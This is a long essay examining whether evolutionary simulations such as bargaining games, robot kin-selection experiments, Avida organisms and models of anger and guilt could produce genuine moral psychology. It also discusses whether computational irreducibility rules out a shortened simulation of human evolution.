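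This addresses a different concern from the one about greedy agents. Skyrms agrees that large changes in who meets whom can change the outcome, and his formulas give the threshold. Near the mixture of greedy and modest agents, a rare fair agent averages 1/4 + *e*/2 and everybody else averages 1/3, so the fair agent does better only if *e* is above 1/6. Skyrms also suspects that the unfair mixture would become unstable again if agents became much better at finding and avoiding each other. D'Arms and colleagues had reported the opposite trend in their simulations. Stronger avoidance by greedy agents always enlarged the unfair range, even when fair agents became equally good at finding each other.

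The critics seem to be right on the main point, and Skyrms concedes much of it. He writes that completing the explanation would require independent arguments for this much correlation. Bargaining with neighbours gives some reason to expect correlation, because clusters form through imitation without anyone choosing partners. But agents on the grid can't move, so a greedy agent surrounded by other greedy agents can't leave to look for modest ones. Whether human ancestors were more like the agents on the grid or the choosy agents is a historical question, and *Explaining the social contract* proposes simulating the population structures that actually existed among them.

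### Robots and Hamilton's rule

Family life is another way for like to meet like. A gene that makes its carrier help relatives will often be helping copies of itself. The biologist William Hamilton worked out in the 1960s when such a gene should spread:

*rb* − *c* > 0,

where *c* is the cost to the helper's fitness, *b* is the benefit to the recipient's, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is 1/2. An act that costs the helper one offspring and gives a sibling three extra ones satisfies the rule, since 1/2 × 3 − 1 is positive. The same act for a cousin, with *r* at 1/8, does not.

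Costs and benefits are difficult to measure in real animals well enough to test Hamilton's rule. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) used simulated robots so they could set the costs and benefits. Eight small robots searched an arena 50 centimetres across for eight food items to push to a white wall. Each robot had 33 genes, which set the connections between its sensors, a few artificial neurons and its three outputs. Two outputs drove the wheels. The third determined whether the robot kept the reward for a delivered item or gave it up, in which case the other seven robots shared a different reward equally.

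Each population had 200 such groups, and robots with higher scores were more likely to pass on their genes. The researchers varied relatedness within groups by changing the number of clones. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of what a robot lost by sharing to what the others gained, and ran 20 populations of each combination for 500 generations. The genes were random in the first generation, and robots shared about half the items they delivered.

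Altruism evolved in every combination where *r* was greater than *c*/*b*, and sharing fell close to zero where *r* was smaller. Where the two were equal, sharing stayed near one-half on average but varied far more between populations, as it should under chance alone. Those runs therefore served roughly as a neutral control for altruism, although selection for good foraging continued. The rule's accuracy is more impressive because its derivations usually assume that each mutation has a small effect, and more than 40% of the mutations tested here changed a robot's performance by over a quarter.

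The third output limits what this experiment shows about the origin of altruism. The robots had to evolve a way to find and push food, but the designers had built in the ability to share, so a robot only needed to turn it on. Winfield describes another experiment by the same group, which came closer to evolving the altruistic act itself. The arena held small tokens, which one robot could push, and large ones, which needed several. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots worked together on the large ones, even though each would have scored higher by pushing small tokens alone.

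Relatedness also mattered in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*. Its first experiment paired robots that had no memory with either clones of themselves or random members of a population of 100. After 500 generations, robots paired with clones helped often. In all ten runs with random partners, helping almost disappeared, and the best robots had evolved to avoid helping, doing it even less than they would have by accident if they couldn't see their partner.

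Biologists still disagree about inclusive fitness, the broader theory behind Hamilton's rule, which counts an organism's effects on its relatives as well as its own reproduction. Recent papers have proposed replacing it with "folk inclusive fitness". Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that the supposed problems come from misunderstandings and that the alternative can't predict the direction of selection by itself. The robot experiments can't settle much of this, because their groups were so simple that the various definitions of relatedness all gave the same number. In real animals, they often give different numbers.

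### Altruism among digital organisms

The organisms in Avida, a widely used research program, are small computer programs, and each one's genome is a list of instructions. *Context matters*, a study of sexual signals, describes how they copy themselves, mutate and compete for resources. Those that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, so no researcher has to rank them.

*Research sheds light on altruism* (2010), Michigan State University's account of an Avida experiment by Jeff Clune, Heather Goldsby and colleagues, describes how digital organisms choose whom to help. The team began with populations altruistic towards their kin, then gave them the ability to sense genetic similarity directly. The organisms evolved to help those that were genetically similar instead of favouring kin as such. This makes sense because relatives sometimes lack a particular gene and strangers sometimes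 have it. Clune suggests that life on other planets might be organised around shared genes rather than families.

The team also gave the organisms a "greenbeard", a visible marker that lets carriers of a gene for altruism recognise and help each other. To the researchers' surprise, the organisms ignored it and kept relying on overall similarity. The marker showed only that an organism met a fixed minimum of altruism. An organism that did the minimum received the same help as a more generous one, so the amount of altruism could not increase.

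Avida organisms can also evolve to die for others. *Suicidal selection* reports experiments on programmed cell death in single-celled organisms, with 30 populations per treatment and about 2,000 generations in each. Kin selection alone was enough for this behaviour to evolve. If the organisms defined kin too broadly, those without the gene for cell death could benefit from the deaths of those that had it. If they defined kin too narrowly, a mutant carrying the gene no longer counted as kin to the others, and the gene failed to spread.

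In these experiments the researchers decided what the organisms could detect about each other. Altruists can also end up together without detecting anything. In *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, a simulated population forms colonies, some more altruistic than others. In one representative run, colony deaths favoured altruism in 72.6% of 80-generation intervals and worked against it in 1.0%. Differences in how often colonies reproduced favoured altruism in 62.3% of intervals and worked against it in 8.5%.

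These results are far from human kindness, but they bear on particular intuitions. People may think a parent owes more to her own child than to a stranger's partly because humans can't read genomes and have to infer kinship from who gave birth to whom. Simulated agents that could sense genes directly might evolve a different idea of family.

### A society of thieves

The agents that Spronck and Berendsen evolved had more possible actions than those in any of these models, but they mostly foraged and stole. The rewards the designers chose help explain the stealing, since a successful theft brought 25 units of health and a cell of food brought at most 20. The agents stole more when food was plentiful.

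As a remedy, Spronck and Berendsen let agents remember who had robbed them and who had been generous. They then tried a public reputation system with three different rules.

| What agents know about each other | Stealing | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about past behaviour | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| How each agent has treated them personally | 36.5% | 0.4% |
| Whether an agent has given more than it stole | 35.0% | 0.2% |
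| Whether it has ever shared | 37.8% | 3.7% |
| Whether it has ever stolen | 20.0% | 0.2% |

Personal memory reduced stealing but had little effect on sharing. Spronck and Berendsen think this is because their agents, which move around and live for at most 100 rounds, seldom met the same partner enough times for memory to encourage sharing. Tit for Tat has the same difficulty when matches are short.

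Sharing passed 1% only when a single gift gave an agent a good reputation for life. In that condition, agents evolved rules for sharing with others whose reputation was good or neutral. Sharing averaged 3.7% but varied widely across the 20 societies, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Stealing remained common, perhaps because an agent that had given once could steal without losing its good reputation.

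In Spronck and Berendsen's simulation, giving thieves a permanent bad reputation cut stealing by more than half. The apparent punishment came mostly from other thieves, which evolved rules for robbing any agent with a bad reputation. Thieves therefore robbed each other, and many died before they were old enough to mate. Honest agents did not become any more generous. Spronck and Berendsen had the impression that ethical behaviour is harder to evolve than it seems, and their results support this.

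### How far the results go

Most of these simulations can meet only standard A, reliable cooperation, and most of them meet it only under particular conditions.

| Simulation | Does it meet standard A? |
|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Yes, if enough agents play Tit for Tat at the start |
| Dividing a cake | Usually with neighbours, in about 60% of cases with random pairing |
| Robots sharing food | Yes, when *r* is greater than *c*/*b* |
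| Digital organisms in Avida | Yes, towards genetically similar organisms |
| Spronck and Berendsen's societies | No, except perhaps the few that survived without theft |

None of these models meets standard B, a recognisable moral psychology. A fair agent in the cake model has only a fixed demand, so it can't resent a greedy partner. The guilt model of Cimpeanu and colleagues comes closer, but its designers built the guilt in.

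Of these results, equal division comes closest to standard C, because it matches something people consider fair. But D'Arms and colleagues have "substantial doubts" that demanding half has much to do with a concept of justice. The match also covers only the easiest case, since Alexander and Skyrms stipulate that neither player is needier or has a better claim to the money. When one person has done most of the work, or is hungry, many people would no longer call an equal split fair. An agent in the cake model would still demand half, because it can't detect these differences.

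## Would evolved agents have morality or only behave as if they did?

When a greedy newcomer joins a population of fair agents in the cake model, it gets nothing and soon disappears, but the other agents don't resent what it tried to do. Kitcher (1999), in *Games Social Animals Play*, uses this example to criticise Skyrms. He writes that explaining why agents behave fairly is different from explaining why they have a special attitude towards those who don't. A farmer may be disappointed when a neighbour won't sell him her horse, but he resents it if she takes more than her share of a harvest they brought in together. Skyrms's agents can't make that distinction. Kitcher thinks it is important to have shown that selection can produce fair behaviour, but this doesn't explain the "superstructure of concepts and principles" that people use to judge it.

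D'Arms makes a similar complaint in *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?* (2000). He argues that people who explain morality by evolution tend to say very little about what morality is. He compares Skyrms's model with one plausible account, which defines morality by its sanctions. Roughly, to think an act wrong is to think that the person who did it should feel guilty or that others should blame them. Skyrms's agents feel no guilt and blame nobody, and they stop making greedy demands only because those demands no longer benefit them.

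Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, defends such models but accepts that this criticism leaves modellers with an awkward choice. They can claim to explain altruism, meaning behaviour that helps others to the agent's own disadvantage, but bees do that too and presumably aren't moral. Or they can claim to explain morality, but then they have left out most of it. Their models also make guilt look unnecessary, since noticing that greed leaves them worse off would be enough to keep people fair.

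Harms and Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution of Moral Norms*, reply that an account of morality should explain behaviour first, then why people enforce norms even when doing so leaves them worse off, and finally moral language. They add that modellers have focused mostly on behaviour and their philosophical critics mostly on language.

Their main evidence about enforcement comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a windfall and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. In experiments around the world, students often reject very low offers and report feeling angry about them. Proposers who expect such rejections make offers closer to half.

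Harms and Skyrms describe the remaining work fairly, but enforcement can evolve without anger. This happened when Spronck and Berendsen's agents began robbing known thieves.

### Alliances and standing

Kitcher would begin with the alliances that chimpanzees and bonobos form. If animals compete for scarce food and the stronger of any two takes everything, an animal of strength 4 and another of strength 3 would each lose alone to one of strength 6, but together they can beat it. The alliance lasts only if each gets enough food to make it worthwhile. The loser can then look for allies of its own, and alliances are likely to grow.

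In such a group, an animal has to choose its allies well. Kitcher suggests that each animal keeps a rough rating of the others, which he calls their standing. A member's standing depends on how strong it is, how it has behaved towards the animal rating it and that animal's friends, and how little it demands. Unlike agents in the cake model, agents like this would have a reason to watch how others treat each other.

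Standing is closer to a moral attitude than a fixed demand is, but it rewards meekness as well as reliability. Kitcher points out that a weak animal may do best by accepting poor shares, because stronger partners will then choose it more often. A simulation of these alliances could therefore produce deference as readily as a sense of fairness. Kitcher expected the mathematics to be messy and did not work it out in detail.

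### Why people really punish

J. McKenzie Alexander, who had worked with Skyrms on simulations of bargaining between neighbours, came to doubt that any model of this kind could represent morality. *The Structural Evolution of Morality* (2007) contains many such models, and Alexander explains the doubt in chapter 8. People who punish a cheat want to do it and enjoy seeing the cheat suffer. In a model, a strategy may be labelled "punish", but only its payoff affects whether it spreads. Even if a modeller adds a variable for how good punishing feels, the result is still a rule that connects situations to actions. Alexander wants to know why people "really punish", rather than why they act as if they were punishing.

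Volkov illustrates the problem with an imaginary world whose inhabitants recite two rules every morning: punish anyone who doesn't share evenly, even if doing so leaves you worse off, and stop sharing if your friends have stopped and are doing better. They follow these rules because the rules bring success, and they have none of the motives that moral people have. An evolutionary model would fit them as well as it fits us.

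How much it matters that a model lacks motives depends partly on a dispute about moral judgement. Motivational internalists believe that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong has some motive to avoid it. Externalists think a person could make that judgement without having any such motive, so they are less worried by a model without motives. But they can still agree that most people have moral motives and that an explanation of human morality should include them.

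### Volkov's model of anger

In reply, Volkov first distinguishes what people do from what they feel and are inclined to do. Citizens whom a dictatorship forces to inform on their neighbours may feel guilty and long to stop. Someone who looked only at their actions would conclude that they had no morality. Volkov concedes that no model can show what guilt feels like, but thinks a model can represent what people are inclined to do.

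He takes his definition of morality from emotionism, the view that moral concepts depend essentially on emotions. Psychologists often define an emotion by what triggers it and what it inclines a person to do. For example, unfair treatment triggers anger, which inclines people to correct the offender. A program can represent both the trigger and the inclination.

Emotionism has obvious exceptions. Someone may feel nothing about a wrong they did 20 years ago, or feel intense shame at tripping in front of a person they like. Volkov accepts these exceptions because he needs only one reasonable definition to refute the claim that no interesting definition of morality can be included in such a model.

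His model has 200 agents in a network. Each starts with six neighbours, and he then reroutes about one link in ten at random. Neighbours play a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in Skyrms's example. Unemotional agents receive only these payoffs. Emotional agents lose some points whenever a partner defects against them. If they had cooperated, they may also punish the defector. Punishing lowers their payoff a little, but the satisfaction it brings adds to it.

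In one version, an emotional agent loses 1 point when a partner defects. If it punishes the defector, it loses another 0.5 points but gains 2 points of satisfaction, and the defector loses 2 points. The results for a cooperator that meets a defector are as follows.

| Cooperator | Its payoff | Its payoff without the feelings | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemotional | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Emotional, does not punish | 0 | 1 | 4 |
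| Emotional, punishes | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

A defector would have got 3 points by cooperating, so defection stops paying once its victims punish it more than half the time.

Agents sometimes switch to whichever strategy is doing better in their neighbourhood, but emotional agents start defecting only if the gain exceeds a threshold. Less often, an agent compares its emotional neighbours with its unemotional ones and may change type. Volkov intends this slower process to represent natural selection.

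He ran each version 100 times for 10,000 rounds. With the numbers above, emotional and unemotional cooperators survived side by side. When he reduced the loss caused by a partner's defection to 0.1 and the satisfaction to 1.5, emotional cooperators survived alongside emotional defectors. By Volkov's definition, only the population with defectors is fully moral, because some members of the all-cooperator population have no anger. The all-cooperator population does better on standard A, reliable cooperation, but the one with defectors comes closer to standard B, a recognisable moral psychology.

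Volkov calls his model "woefully bad" as a serious account of anger. Among other things, it leaves out how anger warns onlookers that someone will punish them next time. Another weakness is that agents appear to count satisfaction as part of success when they compare types. In real evolution, enjoying revenge leaves no extra descendants unless it changes what people do. The table shows that without the feelings, an agent that punishes ends up with less than one that doesn't, so the model provides little evidence about whether anger would evolve among agents who got no points for feeling it. Volkov leaves the difference between satisfaction and fitness to future work.

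The model is more successful as a reply to Alexander. If anger is a state that unfair treatment triggers and that inclines people to punish, then people really punish because of it. Volkov's agents have a simple version of this state, and it can influence an agent even when the agent decides not to punish. A critic might answer that a psychopath could learn the same procedure without any anger. Volkov thinks this becomes less plausible as models become more complicated, but complexity alone doesn't help much, since a chess program is very complicated and has no desire for revenge. The added detail would have to make agents behave like angry people in situations where a calculating person would do something else. Alexander is probably right about the existing models, but has not shown that nobody could build a better one.

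### Guilt and apology

Guilt is more puzzling than anger because it leads people to accept punishment and even to punish themselves. Emotion Researcher's *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt* (2016) asks whether guilt might harm the individual and benefit only the group. Rosenstock and O'Connor's *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (2018) looks for conditions in which guilt would benefit the individual.

In the main simulations, agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 95% chance of another round, so a match lasts 20 rounds on average. About 1% of the time, an agent makes the opposite move to the one its strategy prescribes. One such lapse can end cooperation for good. For example, if a hunter who normally shares meat keeps it all one day because he is unusually hungry, his partner may refuse to share next time, and neither may ever share again. Guilt-prone agents avoid this by apologising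 after a lapse, which lowers their own payoff, and by forgiving partners who apologise. Fakers also apologise but keep defecting.

Each agent gets 2 points a round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Ignoring further mistakes, a guilt-prone agent that wins back its partner can expect to gain about 19 points over the rest of the match. A faker gets 3 points in the next round instead of 1, and then has to apologise again. If fake apologies always worked, a faker would have to lose more than a point on each one for faking to be worse than honest cooperation. A smaller loss is enough if some fail, because the victim then stops cooperating for good.

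To see how easily guilt could evolve, Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations of each setting, with different starting populations. When 95% of fake apologies worked, guilt-prone agents took over most often if apologising lost them 0.4 points. When 90% worked, a loss of 0.2 points favoured them most. At lower success rates, any loss made guilt less likely to evolve, because the agents could already recognise enough of the fakers. A population of defectors was always stable, so guilt never took over from every starting point.

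Rosenstock and O'Connor acknowledge that "guilt-prone" describes the agents' behaviour and that the model doesn't represent an emotion. They reason that if selection favours apologising, and guilt makes humans apologise, then selection would also favour guilt in humans. That is reasonable because we already know that humans feel guilt, but the same reasoning doesn't work for a simulated agent. Guilt is only one possible cause of an apology, and in this model the cause is a rule to apologise. The model can therefore help to explain human guilt even though its agents don't feel any.

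The agents of Cimpeanu and colleagues have an internal guilt level, but it rises with every defection, whatever the reason. It is also unclear which emotion such a level represents. Volkov cites a theory by Ramsey and Deem in which wrongdoers send a costly signal that wins the empathy of others. *An Evolutionary Account of Guilt* objects that this theory doesn't separate guilt from shame clearly enough to show which one it explains. The Rarámuri distinguish the two emotions even though they have one word for both, so a simulation of human moral psychology should probably produce two different states.

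### Does simulated selection count?

Even if an agent had a state with the same triggers and effects as guilt, some philosophers would want to know how it got there. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan argued that a trait's function depends on its history. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is how earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce. On this view, guilt has the function of repairing cooperation only if it spread because it repaired cooperation.

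In a 1987 paper, Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a creature with no history. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and by coincidence turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy goes home and appears to recognise his friends. Davidson denied that it recognised anyone, since it had never met them, or that it meant anything by its words, since it had never learned them. He was thinking about an individual's past, but Millikan's account has a similar consequence for creatures without an evolutionary past. Swampman's heart would pump blood without having the function of doing so, and the discomfort it felt after cheating someone would have no function either.

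Many people find this conclusion hard to accept, since Swampman would apologise for the same reasons as Davidson, as far as anyone could tell. The conclusion also depends on what "function" means. When Volkov defines anger by its function, he means what triggers it and what it does now, and Swampman's anger would have both.

Unlike Swampman, an evolved agent has ancestors, and it has its traits because of what those traits did for them. Millikan's view is a problem for such an agent only if its ancestors' evolution doesn't count. John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) argues that a program that simulates understanding need not understand anything, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anybody wet. Someone could similarly argue that simulated evolution doesn't count because simulated ancestors never really survived or reproduced.

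Robert Pennock, a philosopher on the Avida team, rejects this conclusion. "Avida is not a simulation of evolution; it is an instance of it," he told Discover (2005). He argues that it lacks nothing essential to natural selection. In one experiment, the team rewarded organisms for performing simple operations on numbers and gave larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest was comparing two binary numbers digit by digit, and the shortest program the team's director could write for it had 19 lines. Organisms evolved this ability in 23 of 50 runs, but never when the team removed the rewards for simpler operations.

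The successful organisms could compare numbers because their ancestors had copied themselves faster when they could do all or part of this. That is the kind of history Millikan has in mind, and it took place in the memory of a real computer. *Introduction to Digital Evolution* supports Pennock by noting that nobody calls plant evolution a simulation of animal evolution, although the two can proceed very differently.

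In *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007), Pennock explains how one system can be both a simulation and the real thing. A simulation always captures some relevant property of its target and leaves out another, and which properties are relevant depends on what people want to know. Avida has no cells or DNA, so it is a simulation of the evolution of living things, but it is also an example of evolution.

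Pennock's argument is convincing for programs in which individual agents leave copies of themselves. It doesn't work for replicator dynamics, where an equation calculates what share of a population would be greedy and no greedy agent exists. Skyrms's basic cake model works this way, and so do the simulations in which Rosenstock and O'Connor measured how easily guilt evolves. Searle's comparison therefore suits them well. Even in a program like Avida, the food is only a number. A simulated human lineage could have a real history of selection, but it would be a history of programs competing with other programs. If guilt evolved in that lineage, its function in Millikan's sense would be to repair cooperation between those programs.

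### What an agent would need inside it

A history entirely unlike ours could still give an agent a recognisable moral psychology. Standard B also doesn't settle whether the agent feels anything, which matters more for whether anyone should run the simulation. But the agent needs more than a rule for each situation. Rosenstock and O'Connor list several effects of guilt in humans. People who expect to feel guilty are less likely to do wrong, people who already feel guilty try to make amends, and others punish them less when they show it. Separate rules could produce each of these effects. For an agent to have something like guilt, a single state should connect them, and the agent should sometimes act against that state, as the informers in Volkov's dictatorship do.

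The state also has to respond specifically to wrongdoing, not just to any loss or disappointment. Volkov's emotional agents can't tell these apart. An agent that defects loses points when its partner defects too, as if it resented being treated as it treats others. People can be hypocrites in the same way, but they can often see that they have no right to complain. They also get angry when someone cheats a stranger, whereas Volkov's agents react only to what happens to themselves.

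Researchers could test for a state like guilt by removing individual components of an agent, as they can with an organism in Avida. If removing one component made the agent stop apologising and also made it more willing to cheat when no one could find out, that would be good evidence that the component worked something like guilt. If only the apologies stopped, the component was probably just a rule for apologising.

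## Does computational irreducibility rule out a shorter simulation?

Any practical simulation of human evolution has to leave out almost everything that happened. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has studied simple programs whose outcomes seem impossible to find without running every step. If human evolution is like that, a shortened version might end up nowhere near human morality.

### A process without a shortcut

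Many of Wolfram's examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white. All the cells change at once, and a cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so a rule needs only eight entries, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. With 1 for black and 0 for white, this is rule 30:

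| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour of the cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule gets its number from the bottom row, since 00011110 is 30 in binary. A single black cell develops like this:

```
Start    □□□□■□□□□
Step 1   □□□■■■□□□
Step 2   □□■■□□■□□
Step 3   □■■□■■■■□
Step 4   ■■□□■□□□■
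```

The pattern keeps growing, and much of it looks random. There is no obvious way to work out the colour of the middle cell at step 1,000 without working out the steps before it. By contrast, it takes only one division to work out that a million days from now will be one weekday later than today.

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its exact outcome with less computation than running it takes. He suspects that most processes that look complicated are irreducible, though this is hard to prove for any particular one.

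### Wolfram's argument about human goals

In *A Short Talk on AI Ethics* (2016), Wolfram applied computational irreducibility to values. He said that there are as many possible goals as possible programs, and that "there's no abstract way to choose between them". People's goals, he argued, come from their biology and the history of their civilisation, and producing those goals took a great deal of irreducible computation. He concluded that no simple principle could capture what people want from AI.

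Wolfram's argument seems to count against simulated evolution, though he wasn't discussing it. If human goals don't follow from any principle, nobody can deduce them, and if the history that produced them was computationally irreducible, a shorter computation might miss them.

The first of these points doesn't rule out a simulation, because any values it produced would come from running a process, as they did in history, rather than from deduction from a principle. Irreducibility limits what anyone can predict about the exact outcome without running the process, but it doesn't prevent anyone from running it.

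Computational irreducibility is a serious objection to a shorter simulation, because nobody can rerun the whole of Earth's history. But irreducibility concerns the exact outcome, which includes the position of every grain of sand. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) describes an automaton in which every cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow an irreducible rule, while the digits follow a very simple one. Nobody could predict the whole row without running the automaton, but someone could predict the digits without computing the letters. Whether a shorter simulation could produce moral dispositions depends on whether they are more like the digits or the letters.

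### Simplify first or run first

Replacing a detailed description with a simpler one that tracks only large-scale variables is known as coarse-graining. Israeli and Goldenfeld, who are both physicists, tried to do this for all 256 rules. They looked for a way to summarise blocks of cells, together with a simpler rule that acts on the summaries. The two have to satisfy

P(f^(T·t)(a)) = g^t(P(a)),

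where *a* is the starting row, *f* is one step of the original rule, *P* is the summary and *g* is one step of the simpler rule. *T* is how many original steps each simple step replaces. In words, running the full process and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and then running the simpler process. This has to hold for every starting row and any number of simple steps, *t*.

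One of Israeli and Goldenfeld's examples is rule 146, whose behaviour looks random. Under this rule, a cell is black at the next step only if it and its two neighbours currently form the pattern 111, 100 or 001, where 1 is black and 0 is white. Israeli and Goldenfeld divide the row into blocks of three cells and count a block as black only if all its cells are black. A solid black strip then develops as follows.

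| | Rule 146, in blocks of three | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 000 111 111 111 111 111 000 | 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 |
| Step 1 | 001 011 111 111 111 110 100 | |
| Step 2 | 010 001 111 111 111 100 010 | |
| Step 3 | 101 010 111 111 111 010 101 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |

The summaries follow rule 128, under which a cell becomes black only if it and both neighbours are black. One step of rule 128 turns the first summary directly into the last. Rule 128 is also easy to predict, since every black strip loses a cell at each end per step until nothing is left. But the summary leaves out the patterns spreading outwards at the edges. A small change in the cells it leaves out can spread through the detailed pattern without ever changing a later summary.

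Israeli and Goldenfeld found at least one valid simplification for 240 of the 256 rules. They found none for the other 16, which include Rule 30. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2005), they say they suspect that the search failed for these rules only because it ran out of computing power. Even with blocks of only four cells, the possible blocks can be sorted into black and white in 65,534 ways.

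Their most important success is rule 110. It is universal, so with the right starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can, and it is therefore irreducible. Yet it has a completely predictable simplification. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so a summary that marks only blocks with that sequence is blank after the first step, which is correct but not useful. They also found a more interesting summary for a universal automaton with 14 colours, which follows three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything else.

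### What this means for evolution

Israeli and Goldenfeld's results refute the claim that an irreducible process can't have a simpler version, but they don't show that human evolution has one. The cellular automata they studied have no inheritance or selection, and every cell follows the same short rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld think this repetition is why they could simplify so many of the automata. Using blocks of two cells, they simplified about a third of the 256 rules. The same method worked on random four-colour rules of equal size about once in 16 million attempts.

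A researcher also cannot always keep the variable of interest. In rule 184, a simple model of traffic, black cells are cars that move forward whenever the space ahead is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a summary that distinguishes empty road, moving traffic and jams, which is roughly what a traffic planner would want. For rule 110, their best fully predictable summary tracked only a sequence that never appears.

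The bargaining models of Skyrms and Alexander show how this could work with something closer to morality. If a very large population pairs up at random to divide a cake, the share of people using each strategy is enough to calculate the shares in the next generation. Replicator dynamics tracks only these shares, so it is already a good simplification of a population of individuals.

On a grid, the share of fair agents is not enough to predict what happens. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 agents are fair and demand five dimes out of ten, while the rest are greedy and demand six. Any meeting with a greedy agent pays nothing, because the demands add up to at least 11. If the fair agents form a solid block, the block grows until everyone is fair. If they are scattered so that no two are neighbours, nobody earns anything, so nobody has a reason to copy anyone and the share of fair agents stays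 at 1% forever. A summary of the population would therefore also have to record how the fair agents are clustered.

A simplified human past might similarly need to preserve who dealt with whom, but not what each person ate on a given day. This is hard to check. Israeli and Goldenfeld could compare the simple rule with the full one, but nobody can run the full version of human evolution. Researchers can still compare a simple model with a slightly more detailed one. If the added detail changes the result, the simple model has left out something that matters. If the result stays the same, that is some evidence that the detail can be left out, though another detail that nobody thought to add could still matter.

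Most people also wouldn't need an exact match, which Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition requires. Agents that felt guilt in nearly the same situations as humans would satisfy almost anyone.

### Wolfram's evolving patterns

Wolfram has since applied his methods to evolution itself in *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* (2024). In his model, the rule of a cellular automaton represents an organism's genes, and the pattern it produces represents the body. Wolfram starts with a rule whose pattern dies at once and changes one randomly chosen entry at a time. He keeps a change if the new pattern lives at least as long as the old one but still dies eventually. With three colours, only 52 changes are possible at each stage, but this process readily produces elaborate patterns that live for hundreds of steps.

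Wolfram's explanation is that selection favours rules with a simple property, in this case a long life, however they achieve it. There are usually many complicated ways to do so, and random changes tend to find one. When he selected for a lifetime of exactly 50 steps, most runs with three colours got stuck close to the target. With four colours, which allow vastly more rules, most runs reached it.

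In *Foundations of Biological Evolution*, Wolfram looked for reasons why the successful patterns live so long, and usually found none. One rule produces a shape like a blade. Once the blade has formed, it is easy to calculate that it must come to a point, because its left edge moves one cell every seven steps and its right edge moves four cells every twelve. But the only way to find out that a single cell will turn into a blade is to run the rule. In one set of two-colour rules, only about 0.2% of the possible evolutionary paths led to the longest-lived pattern. Wolfram also argues that no simple change in what selection favours could make evolution retrace its steps exactly.

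This seems to be a problem for a designer, because even when the goal is simple, the means of reaching it may be complicated, inexplicable and different each time. Moral dispositions are presumably among the means, since natural selection favoured leaving descendants and guilt evolved as a result.

*What's Special about Life?* (2025) is more encouraging. In it, Wolfram set goals such as ending with three equal blocks of red, blue and yellow after 50 steps. One run took about 4,000 mutations to succeed. Its patterns became complicated early on but lost most of that complexity as they approached the goal, and the final pattern was almost completely regular. Wolfram measured this by compressing the patterns with ordinary file-compression software. The compressed size typically rose and then fell.

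He describes the regular parts as pockets of reducibility, where an irreducible system behaves simply enough for someone to explain it. He uses "bulk orchestration" to mean the way many such parts work together to achieve an overall purpose. He thinks a theory of bulk orchestration could apply to living things in general, though it would leave out historical accidents.

How much irreducible behaviour disappears depends on the goal. Patterns that Wolfram evolved to live for exactly 50 steps mostly stayed complicated, because the goal fixed only their lifespan. When he asked for equal amounts of four colours at step 50, some patterns had equal amounts only at that step, and changing one cell ruined the result. He then accepted a mutation only if the pattern did equally well after a few random disturbances. The solutions that met the goal exactly under this stricter test were usually simple.

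### Are moral dispositions in such pockets?

If Wolfram's results carry over to morality, a simplified simulation is most likely to reproduce the dispositions that had to work in many different conditions. Guilt is a plausible candidate, because it moves people to repair cooperation, which is useful with many kinds of partner and after many kinds of mistake. People in very different cultures also seem to feel it. By contrast, exactly how much more people felt they owed a second cousin than a third cousin probably made little difference to their survival. Selection would have left such details largely free to vary, so a simulation would have little chance of matching them.

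If this argument is right, a shorter simulation is most likely to meet standard A, reliable cooperation, and least likely to meet standard C, the particular intuitions humans have. But the argument is only an analogy, because Wolfram's patterns evolve towards goals he chose and don't interact with others they could cheat or help.

His later work on games comes closer to social life. Wolfram (2026), in *Games between Programs*, criticises Axelrod's tournaments for including only the strategies people submitted. He instead took all 22 strategies that a machine with two internal states can follow in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and had each play all the others. The winner was "grim trigger", which cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever. Tit for Tat ranked well down the list. Grim trigger took the lead only after 13 rounds, and among the 956 strategies with three states,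 the final order took more than 500 rounds to emerge.

Wolfram concludes that there is usually no way to find the best strategy except to run the competition. That may be true of large programs, but the smallest ones are hardly irreducible. After at most three rounds, any two of the two-state machines settle into a cycle of at most four rounds, so anyone who has seen the cycle once can predict the rest of the match. Some other contests are hard to predict. When two strategies based on cellular automata played matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the moves match and the other if they differ, it still wasn't clear after 500 steps which would win.

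Grim trigger is at least easy to explain, and it looks something like a moral disposition to cooperate with those who have never betrayed you. But its success depends on what Wolfram's model leaves out. His players never make the kind of mistake that apologies repair in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, and grim trigger would never forgive such a mistake. The ranking also counts every strategy once, including very poor ones. In an evolving population, the poor strategies would become rare, and a strategy that did well by exploiting them would lose its advantage.

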